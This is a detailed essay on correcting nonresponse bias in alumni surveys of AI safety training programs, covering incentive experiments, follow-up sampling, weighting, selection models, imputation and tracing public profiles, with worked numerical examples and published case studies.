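Lotteries are cheap, but they don't always raise participation. In a Norwegian trial, *Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, neither a scratch card nor entry to a prize draw raised participation, which was 66.4% among people offered the scratch card and 64.7% among those offered the draw. Telephone reminders brought in a further 15.3%. Pforr et al. (2015) found that cash had more effect than lottery tickets in German surveys.

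### Experiments on graduates

The US National Survey of College Graduates has run more than one randomized experiment on incentives. *Monetary Incentives in U.S. Government Surveys* (Shettle and Mooney, 1999) describes a 1992 trial in which 674 randomly chosen graduates got a $5 check with a 20-page booklet and another 675 got only the booklet. By 2023 the survey was sending a $30 debit card to the fifth of its new sample with the highest combination of statistical weight and predicted reluctance to answer, and it kept paying them in later rounds. *2023 National Survey of College Graduates Incentives Experiment Report* (Bottini and Pedretti, 2024) describes an experiment in which the Census Bureau withheld the card from some of these people at random.

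| Group | Incentive | People with / without it | Response with it | Response without it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, after the first mailing | $5 check | 674 / 675 | 67.8% | 53.9% | 13.9 |
| 1992, after all follow-up | $5 check | 674 / 675 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 2.0 |
| 2023, never paid before | $30 card | 11,000 / 2,000 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 11.7 |
| 2023, paid once before | $30 card | 5,600 / 400 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 18.5 |
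| 2023, paid twice before | $30 card | 5,400 / 400 | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0 |
| 2023, paid three times before | $30 card | 4,200 / 300 | 64.5% | 42.8% | 21.7 |

The 1992 response rates exclude people whose mail was returned undelivered, which makes them look higher than the 2023 rates. Monetary incentives clearly raised response rates in both years, although in 1992 a second mailing, phone calls and home visits eventually got nearly as many responses without them.

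It is much less clear that the money changed the results. Shettle and Mooney compared the two groups' answers to 148 questions and found significant differences on eight, about as many as chance would produce. However, they could not separate out the people who answered the first mailing, when the gap in response was largest. In 2023, respondents' demographics were mostly the same with and without the card. Among people who had been in the survey for several rounds, the share with jobs was more than four percentage points higher for those offered the card. The difference was not statistically significant, but the unpaid groups were so small that the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

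Another US study, Baccalaureate and Beyond, follows people after they finish a bachelor's degree. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Results of the B&B:16/17 Field Test Experiments* (2017) describes a test on graduates who had not answered an earlier interview. One randomly assigned group was offered $10 in advance and $20 on completion, and the other was offered $30 on completion. The first group's response rate was 37.2%, compared with 25.0% for the second. But the first group also got more phone calls and an earlier offer of a shorter interview, so the timing of the money may explain little of the gap. The groups did not differ significantly in the share who had worked since graduating (94% and 91%).

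Of the 361 graduates offered the advance payment, 77 (21%) accepted, mostly through PayPal. Only 34% of those who accepted completed the interview, slightly below the rate for the whole group. The agency dropped the payment from its plans for the main study. People may feel less obliged to reciprocate when they have to claim the payment first, and an emailed payment link would have the same problem.

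A shorter questionnaire may raise response rates as much as money does. *Results of the B&B:08/18 Field Test Experiments* (2018), from the same agency, describes a survey that offered all remaining nonrespondents a version with about ten questions after ten weeks. The response rate then rose from 48.6% to 61.3%, but there was no comparison group, so some might have completed the long version anyway. Mentioning a graduate's major in the letters made no detectable difference, and neither did sending emails from the agency instead of its contractor.

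### Whether money brings in different people

Leverage-saliency theory predicts that money will have the most effect on people who don't care about the topic. Shettle and Mooney cite a study by Baumgartner and Rathbun that fits this well. A $4 incentive raised the response rate from 63% to 78% among people to whom the topic mattered little, but only from 86% to 88% among people to whom it mattered a lot. If an alumni survey had the same result, many more people who had left the field would respond.

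Other tests have been less clear. In *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), Robert Groves and colleagues chose survey topics that would attract some people more than others and randomly varied the incentives. Their results were mixed on both whether interest in the topic produced bias and whether money reduced it. Pforr et al. also found mixed effects on bias in Germany. In the 1992 trial, scientists and engineers were more likely than other graduates to answer by mail, by 9.8 percentage points without the check and 7.1 with it, but the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. Among people who got no check, the gap disappeared after phone calls and home visits.

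The most direct evidence comes from Norway, and it is not encouraging. For *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues worked with Statistics Norway on a survey about jobs during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The agency drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited 92% of them to answer online. Each person had a randomly assigned chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a card worth 1,000 kroner (about $110) for completing the survey. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of a prize and about 51.6% among those with the two highest chances. Because the agency had everyone's employment and earnings records, the researchers could compare participants with people who never answered.

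Participants and nonparticipants differed substantially in their work and earnings, and adjusting for many recorded characteristics did little to reduce the difference. Offering better odds of a reward raised participation but also made the bias worse, because the people it persuaded differed even more from nonparticipants than those who took part at lower odds.

Reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction from larger rewards. Dutz and colleagues think this is because there were two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation and didn't think the reward was worth their time, while others never saw it and might have answered if they had. The evidence suggests that the two groups differed from participants in opposite ways. A larger reward can persuade only people who have read the invitation.

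This was a single survey in an unusual month, and another population could behave differently. Still, checking the outcomes themselves is a better test than comparing respondents' age or sex. Shettle and Mooney concluded that incentives should reduce bias, since they raised response by similar amounts in every subgroup that could be checked. The Norwegian records show how that inference can fail.

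Paying alumni to respond could correct an inflated estimate of the share who work in AI safety, or it could make the estimate too low. Chen, the imaginary alumnus at a trading firm, might answer for $50 but not as a favor, and his answer would lower an inflated estimate. But $50 may appeal more to alumni who are between jobs than to well-paid researchers at a frontier lab, and if enough of the added respondents are looking for work, the survey could undercount alumni in safety jobs.

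### Randomized incentives as a test for bias

A program can learn something about nonresponse bias without employment records by randomly varying how much it pays alumni to answer its survey. Randomly assigned groups have the same outcomes on average, so if the better-paid group answers more often and reports different outcomes, the added respondents must differ from those who would have answered for less.

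Suppose a program offers nothing to 100 alumni and $50 to another 100, chosen at random. In the unpaid group, 40 answer and 32 of them (80%) work in the field. In the paid group, 60 answer and 42 (70%) work in the field. The payment added 20 respondents, ten of them from the field, so the added respondents' share is 50%. With *p* for each group's response rate and *R* for its outcome figure, the general formula is

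$$\frac{p_{\text{paid}}R_{\text{paid}} - p_{\text{unpaid}}R_{\text{unpaid}}}{p_{\text{paid}} - p_{\text{unpaid}}} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.70 - 0.40 \times 0.80}{0.60 - 0.40} = 0.50$$

The formula holds only if the money deters nobody from responding and doesn't change people's answers. It also gives no direct information about the 40 people in the paid group who didn't respond. They might resemble the 20 who responded because of the money, but extending the pattern to them requires a model.

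Most safety programs are too small for this test. A gap of ten percentage points between groups of 40 and 60 respondents could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level, a program would need about 1,200 alumni. Dutz and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study that had used incentives to look for bias and had found little. They concluded that, for all but one of its variables, the study was too small to detect differences that mattered. In their own survey, answers differed significantly between incentive groups.

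An online course with thousands of former students could run the test. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of the Norwegian study that this need not cost extra, because a program that already planned to pay people can vary the amounts within the same budget.

### Following up a random sample of the silent alumni

A small program can improve its follow-up by concentrating on a random sample of nonrespondents, a method called *second-phase follow-up*. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed mailing a questionnaire to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't return it. The interviews cost much more per person than the mailing, but because the sample is random, a few nonrespondents can represent all of them.

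Suppose a hypothetical program has the same numbers as the 2024 MATS survey. Of its 157 alumni, 72 respond, and 56 of those (78%) work in the field. Staff then draw 30 of the 85 nonrespondents at random and keep trying until they reach all 30, using methods such as phoning, writing to a former mentor or offering $50. Of these 30, 15 (50%) work in the field.

Each of the 30 stands for 85/30, or about 2.8, silent alumni. The 15 in the field therefore represent 42.5 people, who join the 56 already known, and 98.5 out of 157 is about 63%. Written as an average of the two groups' figures, weighted by size, the estimate is

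$$\frac{72}{157} \times 78\% + \frac{85}{157} \times 50\% \approx 63\%$$

Counting all 102 answers equally would give 71 of them, or 70%. That is too high because the answers include everyone who responded at first but only about a third of those who didn't.

The estimate has a sampling error that the original survey did not have, because another draw of 30 names might have included 12 or 18 people from the field. The usual 95% margin is

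$$\frac{85}{157} \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} \times \frac{85 - 30}{85 - 1}} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

The last fraction under the square root makes the margin smaller because 30 is a large share of 85. The program can publish 63%, with a range of 55% to 71%. Before the follow-up, the worst-case bounds were 36% and 90%, so about 30 conversations reduced the range from 54 points to 16. The new range accounts for sampling error but not for false answers.

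Expecting to reach all 30 is optimistic. Shettle and Mooney used the same method in 1992, when they could afford to pursue only a random two-thirds of the people who had not answered by mail. Callers interviewed 30% of the people they tried. Home visits to people the callers had not reached led to interviews with 56% of them. A fellowship has better contacts than a government survey, such as mentors and former teammates, but it should still expect to miss some alumni.

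Suppose six of the 30 never respond, and 12 of the other 24 (50%) work in the field. The estimate for all alumni stays at 63% if the six are like the 24, but this is a weak assumption because the six have ignored every attempt to reach them. If none of the six works in the field, the share in the sample is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and the estimate for all alumni is 57%. If all six do, the sample share is 60% and the estimate is 68%. Adding the sampling margin at both ends gives a range of roughly 50% to 76%.

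Replacing the six with other silent alumni who are easier to reach would bring back the original bias, because the replacements would again be people who are willing to answer. It is better to choose 30 alumni the program can pursue properly than 60 it will give up on after two emails.

Following up with too small a sample of nonrespondents makes the survey weights uneven and the estimates less precise. An earlier round of Baccalaureate and Beyond kept only about a tenth of the people who had not answered its first interview, so each had to represent about ten. The National Center for Education Statistics later looked into keeping more of them for this reason.

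### Sending everyone more reminders

Sending more emails to all 85 silent alumni would be far cheaper. Suppose 43 of them work in the field, so the true share for the program is 63% (99 of 157). Three reminders bring in 30 answers, 21 of them from people who work in the field, because such alumni are still more willing to reply. The program now has 102 answers, as many as it would have after a perfect second-phase follow-up, and its response rate has risen from 46% to 65%. But the share of respondents working in the field is 75% (77 of 102), only slightly closer to the true 63% than the original 78%.

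The reminders are still worth sending. They raise the number of alumni known to be in the field from 56 to 77, a count that is useful to a funder whatever the other alumni are doing. They also reach people who missed the first email. But they can't show what the remaining 55 are like, because the 30 new respondents weren't chosen at random.

Repeating the same kind of follow-up eventually stops helping. *Science and survey management* describes Robert Groves and Steven Heeringa's argument that each phase of a survey approaches a limit in how far it can change the estimates, after which researchers may need a different approach to bring in different people. For example, in the 2016–17 Baccalaureate and Beyond test, the agency tracked how much the people who had not yet answered differed, on average, from the typical respondent in traits such as age, sex and type of college. This difference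 fell sharply in the first 20 days and only slightly after that, though many more people answered later.

In the 1992 trial, a second mailing cost $1.74 for each person who needed it, phone follow-up $18.31 and a home visit $72.10, which is why researchers sample before using the expensive methods. A safety program's costs would differ, but the methods would rank similarly. If finding and calling each of 30 alumni takes an hour of staff time at $40, and each gets $50, the follow-up costs $2,700. Doing the same for all 85 would cost $7,650. Three reminders might take an hour of work in total.

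A sensible plan is to send everyone two or three short reminders, then pursue a random sample of those who still haven't replied. If only 15 or 20 people are left, as in a single round of most fellowships, staff should pursue all of them.

### Objections to paying alumni

Some people worry that paying respondents pressures them to take part, but the evidence on this is indirect. In the 1992 trial, nobody who called the survey's number complained about the $5 check, and no questionnaire came back with an angry note. Of the people who got the check, 4.0% refused to take part, compared with 6.9% of the others, a difference that could be chance. But $5 from the government is unlikely to make people feel pressured. An alumnus who hopes for a grant or a reference from his old program might feel unable to refuse even an unpaid survey, and having an outsider collect the answers would help him more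 than withholding the $50.

Several studies have tested whether paying people makes them answer carelessly, and found little sign that it does. In 1992 the overall rate of skipped or mishandled questions was 14.9% with the check and 16.2% without it, which is not a significant difference. NORC raised a prepaid incentive from $5 to $15 and found no measurable effect on data quality. In Norway, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the official records, and accuracy hardly varied with the size of the reward. These surveys mostly asked about facts, so they may not show whether payment makes people more flattering about the program that paid them. That possibility is a good reason for an alumni survey to ask for facts, such as a job title, instead of a rating.

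Payment could also harm relations with alumni who used to answer for free or who come to expect the money. The 2023 experiment offers some support for this. Withholding the card lowered the response rate by 22 points among people who had received it three times, compared with 12 points among people who had never received it. But the pattern is irregular, since the drop was only 11 points among people who had received it twice. A program that pays alumni to answer one survey should probably budget to pay them for the next one too.

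The 1992 trial gives a reason to expect that the check would instead improve relations with respondents. The survey asked people for details that would help researchers find them again. Those who had received the check left out 26% of these details, compared with 31% for the others. A current phone number may be worth more than the $5 to a program that wants to follow the same alumni for years.

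## Weighting and modelling the alumni who did not answer

Some alumni do not answer even after reminders, payments and phone calls, and the program has to decide how to count them. *Response weighting* counts some respondents more heavily so that they stand in for similar people who did not answer. It is cheap because it uses records the program already has, but it can correct only for differences that appear in those records.

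### How response weighting works

Suppose a program has 150 alumni. Before the survey goes out, staff should record a trait for all of them, whether or not they later answer. In this example the trait is engagement, and alumni count as engaged if they came to an event or replied to a message in the past two years. If answering the survey also counted, every respondent would be classed as engaged, and none could represent the disengaged alumni.

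Next, staff estimate each group's chance of answering from its response rate. Of the 60 engaged alumni, 45 answer (75%), and of the 90 disengaged alumni, 18 do (20%). The weight is the inverse of that chance, so each engaged respondent gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each disengaged respondent gets 1/0.20, or 5. Each disengaged respondent therefore stands in for four others who did not answer.

| Group | Alumni | Answered | Weight | Respondents in the field | Weighted number in the field |
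|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 36 | 48 |
| Disengaged | 90 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 63 | | 45 | 93 |

The raw figure is 45 out of 63, or 71%. The weighted figure is 93 out of 150, or 62%.

Suppose that only a quarter of the 72 silent disengaged alumni work in the field, or 18 people, and that the 15 silent engaged alumni match the engaged respondents, which adds 12. With the 45 known cases, that makes 75 out of 150, so the true share is 50%. Weighting reduced the error from 21 percentage points to 12 by correcting the shortage of disengaged people among the respondents. The remaining error comes from within the disengaged group, where half of those who answered work in the field but only a quarter of those who didn't. That group's answers are missing not at random, so each of its nine respondents with a safety job stands in for too many people.

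*Post-stratification* scales the respondents in each group up to the group's known size. With a single trait, as here, it gives the same result. *Raking* is useful when there are several traits but too few people in each combination of them. It adjusts the weights to match the cohort's totals for engagement, then for another trait such as degree. Adjusting for degree disturbs the match on engagement, so raking repeats both steps until the weights fit all the totals.

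When there are many traits to account for, a regression model can estimate each person's chance of answering. *A Simulation Study to Compare Weighting Methods for Survey Nonresponses* compares such models with simple grouping, using data from the US National Survey of Recent College Graduates. Statisticians also combine the two, and with any of these methods they must decide which traits to use.

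Another US study, which followed students for several years after they started college, adjusted separately for people it could not locate and people who refused, because different traits might predict each. A safety program could do the same, since having an old university address on file might predict that staff can't reach someone, and leaving the field might predict that the person won't answer. If staff can reach 80% of a group and half of those they reach answer, each respondent in that group gets a weight of 1/0.8 times 1/0.5, or 2.5.

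### Traits that help and traits that don't

A trait is useful for weighting only if it is related to both whether alumni answer and the outcome being measured. Suppose the same program had recorded degrees instead of engagement. Of 50 alumni with a doctorate, 28 answer and 20 of those work in the field. Of the 100 without one, 35 answer and 25 of those work in the field. The response rates differ (56% and 35%), but 71% of respondents in each group work in the field, so weighting by degree leaves the estimate at 71%.

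In *Can machine learning effectively reduce potential nonresponse bias?*, a 2026 debate in the newsletter of the International Association of Survey Statisticians, Haziza and Little agree that the useful traits are those related to both whether a person answers and the outcome being measured. Little warns that using a trait that strongly predicts answering but is unrelated to the outcome makes the estimate less precise without reducing bias.

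Weighting can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose half of the 150 alumni took part recently and half long ago. Of the 75 recent alumni, 45 answer, and 30 of those (67%) work in the field. Of the 75 earlier alumni, 18 answer, and 15 of those (83%) work in the field, perhaps because earlier alumni who left the field no longer open the program's emails. Weighting by participation date raises the estimate from 71% to 75%, when the true share is 50%.

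MATS's 2025 alumni survey had respondents from every round up to the eighth, most of them from the sixth to the eighth. Weighting by round would correct any overrepresentation of recent rounds, but not the skew toward engaged and successful alumni within each round.

A better trait to weight by may be the job plans people report on the last day. Bootcamps such as ARENA record these for nearly everyone, and they probably predict both who finds a safety job and who answers later. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round, 12 had a confirmed job or were in a hiring process, and 14 had neither. Suppose that a year later ten of the 12 answer a survey, nine of them working in safety, and five of the 14 answer, two of them working in safety. The raw share working in safety would be 73% (11 of 15), and weighting the two groups by their original sizes would lower it to 63%.

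### The cost in small cohorts

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people. In the example with 150 alumni, one more disengaged respondent in the field would raise the figure by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for an engaged one. Statisticians often express the loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

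$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{150^2}{45 \times 1.33^2 + 18 \times 5^2} \approx 42$$

After weighting, the 63 answers are about as precise as 42 unweighted ones. The 95% margin grows from about ±9 points for the raw figure to about ±13 for the weighted one. Both margins account only for chance, and they hold only if the alumni who did not answer resemble the respondents used to represent them.

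Some statisticians cap large weights to limit this problem. With a cap of 3 instead of 5, the figure in the example would be 66%, so the cap would bring back part of the bias that weighting removed.

In a single round of most fellowships, some groups will have no respondents. Splitting thirty people by engagement, degree and region, with two categories each, makes eight groups averaging fewer than four people. At the response rate in the example, most groups would have one or two respondents and some would have none. Weighting can't represent a group with no respondents, so staff have to merge it with another group and assume that the two have similar outcomes. A program this small should weight by one trait with two categories, or combine several rounds before weighting.

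### Why the UK's graduate survey stays unweighted

The UK's Graduate Outcomes survey goes to nearly everyone who finishes a higher education course, about 15 months afterwards. The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), which runs it, has tested weighting repeatedly and decided against it. HESA's *Should we weight* describes the first test, which covered people who graduated in 2017–18. Weighting made little difference to the share in work or study, and according to HESA's *Data analysis*, it made most estimates slightly less precise.

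HESA commissioned researchers at the University of Essex to test weighting on the next year's graduates. They built four sets of weights from traits such as subject, university, degree class, sex, age and home region. They also looked at the share of graduates in highly skilled work or study, which is a closer parallel to a job in AI safety. *Exploration of statistical weighting in the Graduate Outcomes Survey* (2021) found that weighting improved only a minority of estimates, and those very little.

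HESA's *Future proofing our approach to weighting* sets out the policy that followed, which is to publish unweighted figures, run a small check every year and plan a full assessment every five years. The next full assessment is expected in 2026. A full assessment takes at least six weeks, so skipping it in other years also lets HESA publish earlier.

The yearly check tests whether the weighted figure for each subject, university and combination of the two falls inside the 95% confidence interval around the unweighted figure. If it does, HESA counts the reduction in bias as zero. This happened in just over 99% of comparisons in the survey's third year and just under 98% in its fourth.

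This rule can miss a real improvement when a group is small. In a cohort a third the size of the first example's, with 50 alumni and 21 answers in the same proportions, the interval around the raw 71% runs from about 57% to 86%. Weighting still moves the figure to 62%, nine points closer to the truth, but HESA's rule would count the improvement as zero. National estimates have much narrower intervals, so a lack of change in them is more informative.

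More fundamentally, the check can detect only the bias that the recorded traits reveal. The Essex researchers noted that none of their traits was strongly related to both answering and the outcomes. Weights built from such traits would barely change the figures, whether the remaining bias was zero or 20 points. HESA's conclusion that there is "no evidence of substantial non-response bias" fairly describes its tests, but it does not show that the bias is small.

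Nathwani's HESA paper *What might lower response rates mean for Graduate Outcomes data* recalculated the results of the 2022–23 survey, which 47% of UK graduates had answered, as if it had closed earlier. At a response rate of 45%, only one of 271 universities and colleges had a figure outside its original interval. Ten did at 40%, and 25 (9%) did at 35%. Nathwani concluded that a lower response rate was unlikely to change most institutions' figures much.

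The simulation removes late respondents, who may not resemble the people who never answered. In a comment on Nathwani's article, Richard Puttock raised the same concern about bias that depends on the outcome itself and not on any recorded trait. He suggested comparing the survey with government data on graduates' employment. Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes 2023-24* reports that the share of graduates giving a complete response fell to 32% in the latest cohort, from 35% the year before, though these rates may cover a wider group than Nathwani's.

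HESA has weighted other surveys. Its *DLHE Longitudinal 2006/07 Survey* describes a follow-up of graduates that was weighted first for how HESA selected people and then for who answered. The decision on Graduate Outcomes is therefore a judgment about one survey and the traits available for it. A fellowship knows far less about the labor market than HESA does, but it may know who still comes to its events and who was applying for safety jobs on the last day. Those traits are probably more useful for weighting than sex or degree class.

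### MIT D-Lab's "representative" sample

Some organizations skip weighting because they believe their respondents are already typical. MIT D-Lab teaches design and engineering for developing countries, and Purdue University evaluated D-Lab's classes from 2002 to 2017. Of the 1,194 alumni who received the survey by email, 114 (9.5%) responded and about 88 completed it. The summary of results calls the sample small but "representative of D-Lab alumni".

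As support, the summary lists the respondents' traits. For example, 73% were women, 68% were US citizens, 29% had studied mechanical engineering, and 75% had been at MIT, with the rest from Harvard and Wellesley. It doesn't compare these with the figures for all alumni, so a reader can't tell whether they match. It also notes that recent alumni were "more common". That might only mean later classes were larger, but if recent alumni were more likely to answer, the sample overrepresented them.

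Anyone with D-Lab's class lists could easily have made the comparison. Suppose the lists showed that half of all alumni were women. Each woman's answer would then need a weight of 0.50/0.73, or 0.68, and each man's 0.50/0.27, or 1.85. According to the summary, 50% of respondents pursued a career in international development or social impact. If 56% of the women and 34% of the men did so, the weighted figure would be 45%. If men and women did so at the same rate, it would stay at 50%.

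The main question is whether people who care about development work were more likely to answer a survey about it, and even a perfect match on sex, citizenship and subject would not answer that. With over 90% of alumni missing, if respondents were 20 points higher than nonrespondents, the survey's figure would be about 18 points too high. In D-Lab's comparison with MIT seniors, 71% of its respondents said D-Lab had helped them develop global awareness, and 53% of seniors said the same of MIT. Some of that gap may come from which alumni answered, and some from the kind of student who chooses D-Lab.

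### Selection models

Weighting assumes that answers are missing at random. The economist James Heckman developed an alternative in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. A *Heckman selection model* describes whether a person answers together with their outcome, and allows the unrecorded causes of the two to be correlated.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a simple version is

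$$\text{answers if } a + bZ + u > 0, \qquad \text{works in the field if } c + v > 0$$

Here *u* stands for everything unrecorded that makes a person more willing to answer, and *v* for everything unrecorded that makes a career in the field more likely. The model assumes that both follow a bell curve and that their correlation is *ρ*. If *ρ* is zero, the respondents are typical. If it is positive, people in the field are more willing to answer, and the raw figure is too high. *Z* affects whether people answer but is unrelated to whether they work in the field.

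Without *Z*, the model has three unknowns (*a*, *c* and *ρ*), but the survey gives only two numbers, the response rate and the share among respondents. Any true share between the worst-case bounds then fits the data equally well. Adding traits such as age makes it possible to calculate an estimate, but if those traits affect both answering and careers, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curves.

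Good candidates for *Z* are rare. Event attendance affects whether people answer, but it is also associated with having a safety job. The number of reminders a person got doesn't qualify either, because staff send more reminders to people who haven't answered. A randomized incentive does qualify, because random assignment gives it no systematic connection with careers, and money offered today can't change the job someone already has. The model also requires that the incentive doesn't change what people report.

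In the hypothetical $50 test from the previous section, with 100 alumni in each group, 40% responded without the offer, and 80% of those respondents worked in the field. With the offer, 60% responded, and 70% of them worked in the field. The model has four unknowns and fits these four numbers exactly if 50% of all alumni work in the field and *ρ* is about 0.7. It therefore implies that only eight of the 40 people who ignored the $50 offer, or 20%, work in the field.

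The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests because it relies on extending a pattern to people nobody heard from. Without the bell curves, the data from the paid group only narrow the share to between 42% and 82%. The estimate is also very sensitive to chance. If 30 of the 40 unpaid respondents had been in the field instead of 32, the model would estimate about 59% for all alumni.

The model can also fail when people have different reasons for not responding. In the Norwegian survey by Dutz and colleagues, people who declined the invitation and people who never saw it seemed to differ from participants in opposite ways, and a model with a single scale of willingness can't describe both.

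### Predicting the missing outcomes

A program can also predict each silent person's outcome and add the predictions to the known answers. In the first example, staff could give each of the 15 silent engaged alumni an 80% chance of working in the field and each of the 72 silent disengaged alumni a 50% chance. That adds 12 and 36 people to the 45 known to work in the field, making 93 out of 150, or 62%. Weighting gives the same result because it uses the same trait and the same assumption.

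In its 2026 impact assessment, the bootcamp ML4Good extrapolates to alumni who did not answer. Its staff say they chose the outcome measures before surveying alumni. The assessment also gives a full cost per outcome, and extrapolation can change such a figure considerably. If the program in the example had spent $450,000, the cost per alumnus in the field would be $10,000 using only the known cases, about $4,800 using the weighted count, and $6,000 using the true count. Donors need the cost both with and without the extrapolation to see how much of it depends on people who never replied.

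Machine learning can make predictions from many more traits than staff could combine by hand. In their 2026 debate, Haziza and Little take opposite sides on whether this reduces nonresponse bias, but they agree on most of what matters to a small program. Haziza argues that it can, because the algorithms find complicated patterns that a statistician might not think to include. For example, distance from London might predict nonresponse only among policy fellows. But he also warns that these methods may need larger samples, that valid margins of error are hard to calculate, and that no method can fully remove bias if the data lack the traits that affect both response and the outcome.

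Little mainly objects that people tend to regard machine learning as free of assumptions. An algorithm learns from the people who answered, so applying it to those who did not usually assumes that similar people in the two groups have similar outcomes. Where that assumption is doubtful, Little recommends a sensitivity analysis. In the example, the overall figure falls by almost five points for every ten points that the disengaged alumni who did not answer fall below the assumed 50%.

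Little also points out that filling each gap with a best guess makes the results look more certain than they are. *Multiple imputation* avoids this by filling the gaps at random many times. For the 72 silent disengaged alumni, a computer would toss a virtual coin for each person, calculate the overall share, and repeat this perhaps 20 times. It would also vary the coin's odds between repetitions, since the 50% comes from only 18 answers. The average of the resulting shares is the estimate, and their spread shows part of its uncertainty.

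A model can predict respondents' answers well and still be wrong about nonrespondents. *Predicting Whether MAIA Worked* (Klinger, 2026) describes a company that coaches small business owners through an AI chat service and built a model to predict users' survey answers from their conversations and profiles. One of the best predictors was whether users said they had carried out the advice. Among users who had answered, the predicted share reporting a benefit was within a few percentage points of the actual share. Active users who had not answered resembled respondents on these traits, and Klinger concluded that the respondents were not a biased group.

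Klinger concedes that nonrespondents might differ in ways the model does not record. The comparison also leaves out people who had stopped using the service, who may have had the worst results. A model trained on messages in an alumni program's Slack workspace would have the same gap, since people who leave the field often stop posting.

Predictions are even less reliable for measuring what a program changed. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial of cash transfers in Togo. A survey found that the money improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic position. The researchers also estimated these effects using outcomes that a machine learning model predicted from mobile phone data. The approach had successfully predicted who was poor before the transfers, but the effects based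 on predictions alone were mostly not statistically significant. When they combined the predictions with outcome data collected after the transfers, the estimated effects were similar to the survey's.

A model trained on application forms could have the same weakness. It might predict quite well which applicants end up in AI safety, but the forms were filled in before the program and can't reflect its effects.

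Programs can correct alumni figures by checking the predictions with a second-phase follow-up. In the first example, if staff reached a random 24 of the 72 silent disengaged alumni and found six (25%) in the field, the overall figure would fall from 62% to the true 50%, with a margin of about 7 points either way. The predictions for the 15 silent engaged alumni would still be untested, but even if none of them worked in the field, the figure would fall by only eight more points.

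## Tracing alumni through public profiles and publications

Many alumni who never answer a survey have already posted their job online. *Profile tracing* means looking alumni up on LinkedIn, personal websites, employers' staff pages and publication lists, and recording what they do. Nobody has to reply, so tracing removes nonresponse, but it introduces a coverage gap because some alumni have no public profile or haven't updated theirs in years.

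### From a name to a recorded outcome

Staff begin with the list of everyone who started the program and search for each person. People with common names are hard to identify, but staff can compare a profile's university, city and past employers with those on the application form. If they still aren't sure, they should record the match as uncertain.

Staff also have to date the evidence. LinkedIn profiles usually give the month a job began, so staff can work out what someone was doing a year after the program, even if they search three years later. But "2023 to present" may only mean that the person hasn't updated the profile since 2023. A recent paper or a current staff page is better evidence that someone still holds the job.

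Then someone has to decide whether the job counts. A security engineer at a frontier lab, a journalist who covers AI and a PhD student with one safety paper are arguable cases. Staff should write the rule before they see any profiles. Two people should then code the same 20 or 30 profiles separately. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague.

Staff should record "not found" separately from "not in the field". Suppose a program has 100 alumni and 40 answer its survey, 24 of whom work in AI safety. Staff search for the other 60 and find 20 with safety jobs, 25 with other jobs, and no usable trace of 15.

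| How staff use the search | Calculation | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Add only the safety jobs | 44 of 60 | 73% |
| Add everyone they found | 44 of 85 | 52% |
| Count "not found" as "not in the field" | 44 of 100 | 44% |

Adding only the safety jobs found in a search makes the figure less accurate than not searching. This is an easy mistake because staff tend to hear about a former fellow's new job at a safety organization without looking for it. Keeping "not found" as its own category also gives the worst-case bounds, here 44% and 59%, compared with 24% and 84% from the survey alone.

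A program that mixes sources should publish the share of alumni whose outcome it knows, whatever the source. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2025 MADS Employment Report* (2025) does this for an online master's degree in data science. Of 319 people who graduated in 2024, 151 (47%) answered the survey or reported their outcome in some other way. The report doesn't count these two groups separately, so readers can't tell whether those who reported outside the survey were mostly graduates with jobs.

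### Who has no current profile

Tracing finds some of the people surveys miss. Chen, the imaginary alumnus at a trading firm, won't answer an email about his AI safety career, but he probably has a LinkedIn page that names his employer. If he has removed the fellowship from that page, staff can still find him by searching for his name, but an outsider who searches for profiles that mention the fellowship won't.

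Other alumni are harder to trace than to survey. People in national security may keep their employer off the internet. An independent researcher may publish only on LessWrong, under a pseudonym. People settled in a job have less reason to update their profiles than people looking for work. Tracing can therefore miss people both in and outside the field, which makes the overall direction of the error harder to predict than for a survey.

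Publications are dated and rarely disappear, so they are good evidence about researchers. But policy staff, engineers and people who run organizations may do years of safety work without publishing anything. A paper can also appear many months after the work it describes.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that spend a few weeks on a research project. Its organizers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to estimate how many people became safety researchers because of the camp. Arb's survey and its search for publications produced very different estimates.

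Of the 24 people who answered the survey, four (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already heading. Arb then made what it called a conservative assumption, that the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer. This gives four out of 249, or 1.6%.

Arb looked at 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It found 21 (20.8%) who had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-on work. After a closer look, Arb removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course toward AI safety after attending.

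| Source | What Arb counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Survey, with everyone else unconverted | Called the camp pivotal | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| Publications | First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Publications, after a closer look | Plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

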